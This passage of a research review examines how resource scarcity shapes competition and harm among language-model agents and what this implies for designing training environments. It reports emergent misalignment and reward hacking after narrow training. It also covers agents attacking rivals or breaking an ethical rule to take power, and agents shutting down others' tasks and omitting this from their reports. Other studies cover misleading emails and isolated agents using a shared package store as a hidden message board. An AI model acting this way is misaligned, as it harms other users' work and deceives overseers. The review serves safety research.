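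| A firm that copies the model's last price | Keep prices high and never punish a price cut |
| A firm that cheats by undercutting | Match the rival's price cuts |

The models that trained against the cheater retaliated, but their retaliation was strong enough to make cheating unprofitable in only four of nine runs. No model learned to start a price war, although that would have deterred the cheater and paid off in the long run. The models hardly ever tried it, so training had little chance to reinforce it.

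When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models did learn to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war. This is some evidence that a model can learn a costly form of aggression without applying it everywhere. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and nobody tested them outside the market.

Competition does not reliably teach manipulation either. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes training models of up to 14 billion parameters on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players have hidden roles and some try to deceive the rest. Learning was erratic when a model earned 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 but ended around 0.38. A win depends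 on many remarks and votes by several players, so winning or losing gives a model little information about which remarks helped.

The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. The Assassin can win by correctly guessing which player is Merlin, so winning depends heavily on a single judgement. The model playing this role improved steadily with a reward based only on whether it won. It also said less as training went on, often just agreeing with the others until it was time to guess.

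Rewards for particular skills worked better. In a simplified task based on Avalon, one model's accuracy at identifying players' teams rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. In One Night Werewolf, the researchers rewarded a player called the Minion for turning votes away from the hidden werewolf and towards an innocent player. All five models improved, by between 2.1 and 28.7 per cent.

The Minion learned to mislead because the task required it and a win for one side was a loss for the other; scarcity played no part. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether learning to mislead made the model less honest elsewhere, so their results show that a model can learn this behavior but not whether it tends toward it.

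### Lost skill or a changed disposition?

A model trained only on competitive games did worse in a cooperative setting than one trained on a mixture of competitive and cooperative games. *MARS* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, later called MARSHAL, for training a model on games it plays against or alongside itself. The main model, built from Qwen3-4B, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a small version of the card game Hanabi, in which players share a score. Another version learned only the two competitive games.

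The researchers then placed the models in AutoGen, a system in which several agents cooperate to answer questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy in the cooperative system |
|---|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 79.14 |
| Noughts and crosses and poker | 80.34 |
| Those two games and Hanabi | 82.15 |
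| Poker alone | 81.54 |
| Hanabi alone | 81.54 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on cooperative games is necessary for good results in cooperative systems. But the model trained on the two competitive games still did better than the untrained one, so competitive training did not make it a worse teammate. The model trained on poker alone did exactly as well as the one trained on Hanabi alone, which is hard to explain if competitive training damages cooperation.

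The gap between the competitive and mixed models is also small. About half of it comes from AIME, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems, where the mixed model solved two more than the competitive one. Accuracy at mathematics is a poor measure of hostility, since a hostile model may still give the right answer.

The researchers also trained a model on poker against a fixed expert instead of against itself, and it scored zero in all the other games, cooperative and competitive. The model had clearly lost more general abilities, since it failed even at noughts and crosses, but its score in a cooperative game alone might have looked like a refusal to help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the same problem in tests for misalignment, which often fail to distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of capability.

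A better test of disposition would confirm that a model understood a useful fact and how to share it with a teammate, then let the model gain slightly by withholding it. If competitive training increased withholding but not errors, a change in disposition would be the better explanation.

### Spread beyond the training task

Narrow training sometimes produces broad hostility, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, GPT-4o expressed a wish to harm people after training on insecure computer code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described another example in November 2025, in models that had learned to exploit coding tests. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

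*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on either secure or insecure code, then asked them to complete sentences on subjects such as violence and deception. One sentence began with a betrayal by a trusted person. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

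The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually emerged late in training. At the last point before it emerged, the affected models had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average, so the researchers could often avoid it by stopping training early.

The models trained in the competition experiments were far smaller. If bad behaviour seldom spreads this way in small models, finding no spread in them would be only weak evidence that it doesn't spread in large ones. El and Zou call their result emergent misalignment, but they looked for false claims only in the kinds of message the models had trained to write, so they found misbehaviour in the training task without testing whether it spread to other tasks.

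Researchers also disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove it almost immediately, but much of this effect came from the length of the example answers. After controlling for length, the team could switch models between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. A trait that later training can reverse so easily is less worrying than a permanent one, but a company may still release a model that has it.

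The kind of misbehaviour that spreads also seems to depend on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations. Training on fights over a resource might therefore produce its own pattern of misbehaviour, which a general test could miss.

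### Framing the training task

Researchers can reduce the spread by changing how they describe the task to the model during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

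Tan and colleagues then used the same method on data that causes emergent misalignment, including examples of reward hacking. During training they told the model that it was "a malicious, evil assistant", and they removed this instruction for the tests. Misaligned answers became much less common, although the model still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour did not reduce misalignment. Earlier researchers had also found that misalignment spread less when the training data presented insecure code as educational, and Tan and colleagues think this works in the same way.

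A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a simple mathematical model of the effect. As an invented example, suppose a language model seizes a rival's share in 10 per cent of rounds, and training rewards it until it does so in 90 per cent. Ordinary training adds 80 percentage points. If an instruction to seize shares already raises the rate to 70 per cent, training adds only 20. If half of that increase remains once the instruction is removed, the model's original rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent. A stronger instruction should therefore leave less of the bad behaviour behind. But the same weak carry-over applies to useful skills, so a model might also lose half of what it had learned about honest bargaining.

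None of these experiments tested inoculation on models that had trained to compete for a scarce resource. An obvious way to apply it would be to tell a model during training that it is playing a contest in which it may take from others. That might keep the model from treating everyday work as a contest, but it could also make it more willing to attack whenever someone describes a task as one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that inoculation made two of six models more compliant when people explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour.

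The bad behaviour can also remain hidden. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models by telling them that they wrote insecure code, even though that instruction had not appeared in training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which three remedies made misalignment rarer, but certain cues, some of them harmless, still triggered it. A new shortage could be such a cue for a model that had competed under scarcity, and tests run only in abundance would then miss the problem.

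## Language-model agents placed in scarcity without further training

Several research groups have put existing language models, without further training, into simulated worlds or onto shared computers where a resource runs short. These experiments measure how models respond to present conditions, not how scarcity in training affects them. At best, they compare results along one row of the crossover table. The models differ in their training histories, but developers publish too little about them for anyone to sort models into scarcity-trained and abundance-trained.

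### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side in a grid world with no food. Each started with 20 units of energy. Staying still used 1 unit per step, moving used 2, and an agent died when it ran out. An agent could give energy to the other, or kill it and take its remaining energy. The instructions listed these options but did not tell the agents to survive. In a second version, the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

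| Model | Trials with an attack | With an attack, when told it was a game | With sharing (no mention of a game) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini (each) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

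The paper reports percentages, such as 83.3 for GPT-4o, but not the number of trials. Six trials is an inference from the rates, which are all multiples of one sixth, and from the spread of the sharing figures. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared 0.333 times per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, as would result from two acts of sharing in one trial and none in the other five.

Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could be due to chance. With so few trials, a difference that large would arise about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence may instead have led the model to continue a different kind of story.

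The trial also had no version with food, so it cannot show how much of the aggression the shortage caused. In a larger simulation where food grew back, GPT-4o agents often shared energy but still attacked occasionally. The threshold model predicts that agents will give up fighting when food is very scarce if attacks use a lot of energy. In both simulations, an attack used no energy and could gain the attacker up to 20 units, so agents had no reason to stop.

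The paper's summary reports attack rates above 80 per cent for "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are newer than the version of GPT-4o in the trial, never attacked. Developers have since released successors to all eight models, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Breaking the rules with and without need

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, did vary the amount of the resource. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. The copies could draw power from a shared battery or give it to each other. They could also take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes, but their instructions described doing so as "a major ethical violation".

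In the low-resource version, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the medium and high versions, every agent started with enough power to last the whole game. The table shows how many times two of the models used the forbidden grid per 100 turns survived.

| | High resources | Medium resources | Low resources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 65 | 69 |
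| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37 | 53 | 60 |

Both models broke the rule more often when they had less power, but most of the increase came between the high and medium levels, where no agent needed extra power to survive. They seem to have responded more to how much power they had than to whether they needed more to survive. They also broke the rule often when they had plenty of power, so scarcity made existing misbehaviour more frequent.

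Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the 11 models used the grid. One of those five, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, hardly used it at any level of scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the six models with no significant change, also almost never used it. The grid tests exploitation of people outside the group. Agents had no way to attack each other, but they also hardly ever helped each other, with transfers of power close to zero in every model.

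Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two models simulated feelings. After an agent used the grid, the program sent the agent a message saying that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. Qwen's rate in the low-resource version fell from 60 to 13, a much larger change than the difference between high and low resources. With the same moral guidance in its instructions from the start, Qwen used the grid 20.8 times per game, compared with 6.9 times with feedback after the act. The two methods worked about equally well for Gemini.

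### Trade and fighting under pressure

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), a study with a different model, reports that cooperation peaks at medium scarcity. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a small grid and could trade with or attack each other. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and varied how much food each agent used per turn. The per-turn figures in this table are the published totals divided by the length of each game.

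| Food used per agent per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of game (turns) | Trades per turn | Attacks per turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 60 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The peak of 29 trades comes from a single game. The game at the highest pressure lasted only 20 turns, and its agents traded almost as often per turn as those at the peak, so much of the decline in trades comes from agents dying.

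This curve describes trade, while the ecologists' dome, which is similar in shape, describes aggression. The game with the most trades also had 61 attacks, about two for every trade, so agents can evidently trade and fight in the same game. Similarly, most of the Namibian herders who destroyed a partner's money also gave to a shared project. Attacks became less frequent as food got scarcer, rather than peaking in the middle. That would fit the low-food side of the dome, but agents' deaths also left fewer rivals to attack.

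Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce and send messages. Each agent used 2 units of food per turn, as in the games with 76 and 85 attacks, but there were no attacks. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition for mates, which he considers a gentler pressure than the threat of death. But the map was also smaller, the game was shorter, and agents could now send messages, so any of these changes may have contributed to the absence of attacks.

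Early deaths also make it hard to interpret the results of *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents characters ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, and varied how much water each agent used. In the runs they report in detail, the agents added more moral limits to their descriptions of themselves than they removed, although the researchers had expected shortage to erode these limits. The net gain was 14 limits where water was sufficient, and four and three in the two drier worlds.

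That doesn't mean plenty made the agents more principled, because an agent could revise its description of itself only after collecting enough important memories, and many died first. Even with enough water for everyone, only three of the 25 survived, and none did in the drier worlds. Ng and colleagues also tracked what the agents wrote about themselves, which may differ from how the agents treated each other. The researchers do not claim a general effect of scarcity.

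### Fewer jobs and fewer favours

In *The Energy Society*, five small models used up energy with every token they generated and earned it by answering exam questions, which served as jobs. Halving the number of jobs from 12 to six a day had mixed effects. Among agents told to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active to the end, as they had before. One of the two larger models lasted 9.2 rounds instead of 14.0, while the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2.

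The agents also chose the same job more often, with 17.2 collisions per run compared with 12.8, and had to split the pay when more than one succeeded, a form of scramble competition. Even the reduced supply had one job for each of the five agents, so the shortage was mainly of well-paid jobs.

Donations depended more on the agents' goal than on the number of jobs. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any, whether there were 12 jobs or six. When told to maximise the group's total energy, one model donated in 29 per cent of its actions with 12 jobs and 24 per cent with six.

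In a separate experiment with 12 jobs, agents could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for a job. Only one model did so, four times. This low count is weak evidence of peacefulness, because cancelling a reward gave the agent no energy. The researchers did not offer this option when jobs were scarce.

Agents can respond to scarcity by helping less, without attacking anyone, so an experiment that counts only attacks would miss the change. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied how many turns an agent had to finish its own task while it could also do favours for another agent. The favour rate was 86 per cent with 15 turns, 43 per cent with eight and zero with four. With four turns, the agents still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks. When the researchers told them to help if possible, the four-turn favour rate rose to 87 per cent, so the agents had been able to help but did not do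 so unasked.

### Capacity per agent

Johnson's overload experiments used seven agents that ran on very small language models. When the ratio of capacity to agents was below about 0.5, the agents overloaded the system more often if they adapted than if they tried at random. Above that ratio, adaptation helped, and overloads almost disappeared.

The reason is the size of the groups. In the version where agents could sense each other's groups, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus a loner. Three agents acting together overload a system with room for two, but a system with room for four can hold them even if the loner joins.

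"Adaptation" here means changing one number per agent, which sets how far the agent follows its model's forecast of demand, while the language model itself stays the same. At the lowest capacity, the system was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, yet agents that followed the forecast won 84.2 per cent of rounds. These wins must have come mostly from holding back, not from a few agents seizing the resource, because the scoring rewarded agents that stayed away from an overload.

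Johnson's ratio also helps compare the simulated worlds, because their designers used "scarce" for very different conditions. This table shows the number of agents the supply could support divided by the number at the start, not counting any food or water the agents already had.

| Study | Resource | Most plentiful version | Scarcest version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *The Energy Society* | Jobs | 2.4 | 1.2 |
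| Ng and colleagues | Water | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Johnson | Room in a shared system | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pasichnyk | Food | 0.75 | 0.2 |

The "scarce" version of *The Energy Society* had more resources relative to need than Pasichnyk's "low pressure" version, in which the food that grew each turn could feed only 12 of 16 agents. None of Pasichnyk's main games tested abundance, so they cannot show whether fighting stops when there is enough for everyone.

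*ToolSched* (2026) points out that coding agents in separate containers (isolated compartments on one computer) by default have no information about each other. They can still make a shortage worse. If a command fails because the machine is overloaded, an agent may keep retrying it, which adds to the load.

### Taking a resource that is in use

Agents with control over a shared computer can also stop another task to make room for their own. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, tested this with 17 models and 268 situations. Each began with a task, A, that was already using a resource. The researchers then asked an agent to carry out another task, B, that needed the same resource. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the amounts the two tasks need and $C_R$ is the total available, they conflict when

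$$C_A + C_B > C_R .$$

For example, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot run a task that needs 60 and another that needs 30 at the same time. To confirm that the occupied resource was what blocked task B, the researchers checked that B worked when the resource was free, failed while task A held it, and worked again once A released it.

In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. To start a training job, GPT-5.5 shut down a program that was serving an AI model. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get the only suitable room. In 31.9 per cent of such takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

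Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made takeovers less common but did not eliminate them. Giving agents permission to stop local processes made takeovers more common. The agents risked little, since the existing task was an ordinary program or booking that could not resist or retaliate. They also could not tell from their access rights who owned the task or whether they were allowed to disturb it.

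Some of these conflicts would disappear with more capacity, such as a larger processor. Others involved something only one task can hold, such as a particular network port. The 44.5 per cent figure therefore covers conflicts over occupied resources in general and does not measure how agents respond to a falling supply.

### Bargaining over computer time

Agents behave differently when they can negotiate. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents share one computer environment. Each had to rebuild a different program without seeing its source code, and could learn what the program did only by running it. The agents bid credits for time on the machine, exchanged private messages and voted on who should go first. They had individual deadlines and worked through up to four tasks in a row.

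Agents sometimes gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier promise. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." GLM-5.3 agents traded favours in 18 per cent of negotiation rounds and formed alliances in 27 per cent when they had memory, but did neither without it.

Some alliances also shut out other agents. AI judges found that agents favoured an ally over a rival with a similar claim in 2 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rounds, 3 per cent of Kimi K3's and 6 per cent of GLM-5.2's. This is interference competition through votes instead of attacks. Alliances could later break down into bidding wars.

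The bids of GLM-5.3 agents resemble the two sides of the lower threshold for defending food. The table gives the average bid in credits.

| Task | Agents near their deadline | Agents with more time |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

Agents near their deadline bid more than the others in the first two tasks and less in the last two, though the gap was small by the fourth. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had learned to recognise when too little time remained to finish, so time on the machine was worth little to them however urgent the task was. Similarly, a territory with very little food may not be worth defending.

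The researchers varied budgets, deadlines and memory but always provided one machine for five agents, so we cannot tell whether a second machine would have ended the alliances or made them unnecessary. They also did not establish whether the agents' deals left the group better or worse off.

### Misleading messages when stock is low

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and exchanged 2,583 emails. The main AI judge classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned. The misaligned emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices.

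The odds ratio of 1.58 for low stock means that a rate of 12 per cent with ample stock would rise to about 18 per cent. With two other AI judges, the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, which would mean a rise to 15 or 16 per cent, and both results are compatible with no effect. Comparing each agent with itself at different stock levels gave a ratio of 1.51, so differences between agents do not explain the whole association, although this comparison still relied on the main judge.

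Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the estimate was very imprecise. The strongest association was with other agents' behaviour. An agent that had recently received a misaligned message from a trading partner had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Shortage could therefore start a cycle of bad conduct that continues after restocking, but the study did not test this.

Low stock may also make agents careless rather than exploitative. About 65 per cent of the misaligned messages were false factual claims. Agents had looked up at least one checkable claim immediately before only 20.5 per cent of the 755 emails that contained any. An agent busy trying to restock may be wrong about a past payment without meaning to deceive anyone.

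### How far models differ

Models differ greatly in how much they cooperate even when nothing is scarce. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. This 70-percentage-point gap is about three times the change scarcity produced in Qwen's use of the forbidden grid, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

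A new version can also behave very differently from the one it replaces. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

A model's average cooperation rate can hide when it stops cooperating. In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. A test that ended before the final round would make the two models look more alike than they are.

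Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did, which suggests that the differences come from training. The training experiments showed that rewarding a model only for its own payoff can make it greedy, but Affonso's games cannot show which part of commercial training affects cooperation.

A model that cooperates often in these games may not behave peacefully on a shared computer. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's comparison, but in Anthropic's test of three agents with incompatible programming tasks, most of its runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Opus 4.6 may cooperate when given the rules of a familiar game, yet sabotage agents that seem to be obstructing its work.

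### Conflicts among deployed agents

Clear public examples of deployed agents fighting over scarce computing power or a usage quota are hard to find. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Cursor, which makes coding tools, that agents held locks too long. Locks keep others from using a shared resource, but the delays may have resulted from poor management rather than competition. Anthropic based its test of incompatible tasks on behaviour it had seen in deployment, but the test involves conflicting instructions, not a shortage.

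Kumar and colleagues also mention a recent incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed each other to keep commitments. The incident is evidence that agents can organise around a shared resource without permission, but not that scarcity makes them fight.

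*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of them probably from real use, and warns that public accounts often contain very little information. The shortage of published examples is therefore weak evidence that such conflicts are rare. If one agent shuts down another's task, the task's owner may see only a failed job, and the agent responsible may not report what it did.

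## What the evidence implies for designing training environments

Anyone who trains agents to share computing power has to decide how much to provide, whether the agents can see how much is left, what they can do to each other's work, and how to score them. Experiments on agents in training support some of these choices, but the case for others rests on theory or on results from language models that weren't trained for this purpose.

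### A coding team with a fixed quota

Suppose a developer trains four coding agents, each with its own task, on a shared quota of 12 hours of computer time. Each agent could use 5 hours and earns 1 point per hour of useful work, so an even split gives each agent 3 points. This shortage is milder than the one in a scenario built by Paliskara and colleagues, where four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.

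Any agent can kill another's job. This takes time worth 0.1 points, gives the attacker two of the victim's hours and destroys an hour of the victim's work, so the attacker gains 1.9 points and the victim loses 3. With a quota of 24 hours, everyone could use their full 5 hours anyway, so the attacker would gain no useful time and lose 0.1 points. The victim would still lose 1 point if it couldn't redo the work before the deadline.

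The table shows how one attack changes the attacker's reward under different training designs. The numbers are invented.

| Training design | Quota of 12 hours | Quota of 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward for own points | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Reward for own points minus the others' average | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Reward for the team's total | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Own points, with a charge of 3 for each kill | −1.1 | −3.1 |
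| Own points, and the victim kills a job in return | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The simplest design to build is probably the one in the first row with the quota fixed at 12. The agents would then train only in situations where attacking benefits them.

### Varying the supply and letting agents see it

Mixing in episodes with 24 hours would give the agents a reason to stop attacking when there is plenty, but only if they can see the quota. If half the episodes are ample and the agents can't tell which, attacking every time gains 0.9 points on average, so training favours attacks in both kinds. An agent that can read the quota gains slightly more, 0.95 on average, by attacking only in the short episodes.

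This is an inference from incentives, and no published experiment has tested it on aggression. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) supports it indirectly. The study found that richer information about the state of the environment helped language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning do well in environments they had not seen.

Episodes with ample resources use up training time and teach an agent little about working within a limit, but if they are too rare, they may not correct needless attacks. Even if they correct all of them, an attack still gains 1.9 points when resources are scarce. Varying the supply could prevent agents from continuing to attack when resources are ample, but the developer needs another way to prevent fighting during a shortage.

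### Making attacks less rewarding

A penalty of 3 points per kill makes attacks unprofitable at either quota. Of the options here, lowering the payoff of attacking has the best support from simulated agents. Attacks became much rarer when Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage each attack did, and the agents in Gathering fired less when a tag removed the victim for less time. Adding hours to the quota also removes the incentive to attack, but the incentive returns with the next shortage.

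If the training software detects a share $p$ of kills, the expected penalty for a kill is $3p$, which deters an attack only when $p$ is above about 0.63. Below that, training rewards attacks, especially hidden ones.

The developer could instead make attacks impossible by protecting each agent's share. In one version of the token-budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues let only a team leader change jobs. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent that served every user. But the researchers changed only permissions and instructions, and did not train the agents.

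Protection also has drawbacks. Only the leader can stop a runaway job, and in the commons game, harvests were less sustainable without tagging. An agent that could never kill a job in training also had no chance to learn restraint, so its behaviour is hard to predict if it later gets that power. A penalty for killing jobs at least lets it practise restraint.

### Rewarding absolute performance

Under relative reward, the attacker in the example gains even when the quota is ample, because the victim's loss lowers the average the attacker has to beat. The theory is solid, but no experiment in these sources compares absolute and relative reward while holding scarcity fixed.

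Even in a large team, an agent could harm all its rivals at once through something they share. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database. If a developer trained such a team on relative scores, damaging the database might benefit an agent even though killing one rival's job would not.

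Absolute scores aren't always available. It is often easier to judge which of two programs is better than to say how good either one is. A developer who has to use comparisons could compare each agent's work with the work of agents in separate environments, which it can't sabotage.

Rewarding the team's total discourages an attack only if the victim loses more than the attacker gains. In the example so far, an attack loses the team 1.1 points. If the attacker's task were worth 2 points an hour, however, seizing two hours would bring in 3.9 points and the victim would lose 3, so the team would gain 0.9 and training would favour the attack. Something similar may happen in practice. In the token-budget experiment, episodes in which agents killed or shrank others' jobs without consent usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario in which they did not. A developer who trained on that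 score could reinforce takeovers, unless the score also included a measure of consent.

### Training with varied partners

Agents rewarded only for their own points can still learn to cooperate if they train with sufficiently varied partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players each get 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

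Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players. A fixed player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers did not tell the agents whom they faced, so an agent had to work this out from its opponent's moves.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when the fixed players stayed but each agent knew its opponent's identity from the start. So to cooperate, the agents needed both a variety of opponents and a reason to study them during the game.

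To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the effect in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to recognise how its opponent played and switch to the best reply within a single game, without any change to its network. This is called in-context learning.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the opponent's best reply while taking more than half of the gains.
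3. They paired two extorting agents and let both learn. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

Suppose an extorter defects in a quarter of the rounds while its opponent always cooperates. The extorter averages 1.25 points a round and the opponent 0.5. If the opponent stops cooperating and the extorter responds by always defecting, both get nothing, so an opponent that adapts will keep cooperating and accept 0.5. When both players are extorters that also adapt, neither can keep the larger share, and both move towards full cooperation.

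This only works on an agent that adjusts to what its opponent does. An agent that knows its opponent's identity can use a fixed reply from the start, so the opponent can't influence it. This could be a problem for real coding teams, where agents can often see each other's names or model versions. Randomising the names during training might help, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

A more serious limitation is that, during training, the agents defected heavily against fixed players that did not retaliate. We would therefore expect agents in the coding team to show restraint towards agents that retaliate and to take resources from those that don't. Many running jobs have no owner watching them, so training with varied partners would not replace a penalty for killing jobs.

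The game also has no resource that can run short, and the networks were tiny. With one of the two algorithms, some pairs of extorters cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit large language models, because they already learn in context and train on varied data. Piche and colleagues' greedy models mostly trained against copies of themselves, which resembles the version without fixed players. Adding varied partners to that training would be a natural next experiment.

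### Trade and binding contracts

Agents whose tasks differ in value can gain by trading computer time. If two hours are worth 4 points to one agent and 2 points to another, any price between 2 and 4 leaves both better off. But if an agent can seize the hours instead, doing so gets it 3.9 points without paying anybody, so a market alone does little to stop attacks.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents sign contracts that change their rewards. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. The contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5 points, and the payments cancel if both defect.

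| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 0 | −2 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | −1 | −1.5 |
| **Defect, with contract** | −1.5 | −2 |

Defection is better for a player whatever the partner does, unless the two have signed the contract, which makes cooperation better. Selfish players have reason to sign, because each can expect to lose 1 point with the contract and 2 points without it.

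Christoffersen and colleagues also proved a general result for games in which every agent can see the full state. If one agent proposes contracts, any agent can veto them, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every stable outcome has the highest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game.

The researchers then trained groups of two, four and eight agents, including in a version of the commons game without a beam. In that game, the contract made an agent pay the others whenever it ate an apple from a sparse patch. Agents first practised under randomly chosen payments, then learned which to propose and accept. Groups of four and eight collected more with contracts than agents that trained selfishly without them. Two agents had so much room and food that they hardly got in each other's way, and selfish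 training did best.

The theorem does not ensure fairness, because the proposer can keep the whole gain. Its guarantee also fails if more than one agent may propose a contract. The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand, and the software enforced them, so no agent could break one. They did not test whether the agents would still leave sparse patches alone once the contracts were gone.

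In the coding team, a contract could require an agent that kills a job to give the job's owner 3 points. This deters the ordinary attack just as the charge does. If the attacker's hours are worth 2 points each, the attacker still gains 0.9 points and the owner loses nothing, which is better than either banning attacks or leaving them unrestricted. But 3 points might not make up for the loss if the owner needed the job done that night.

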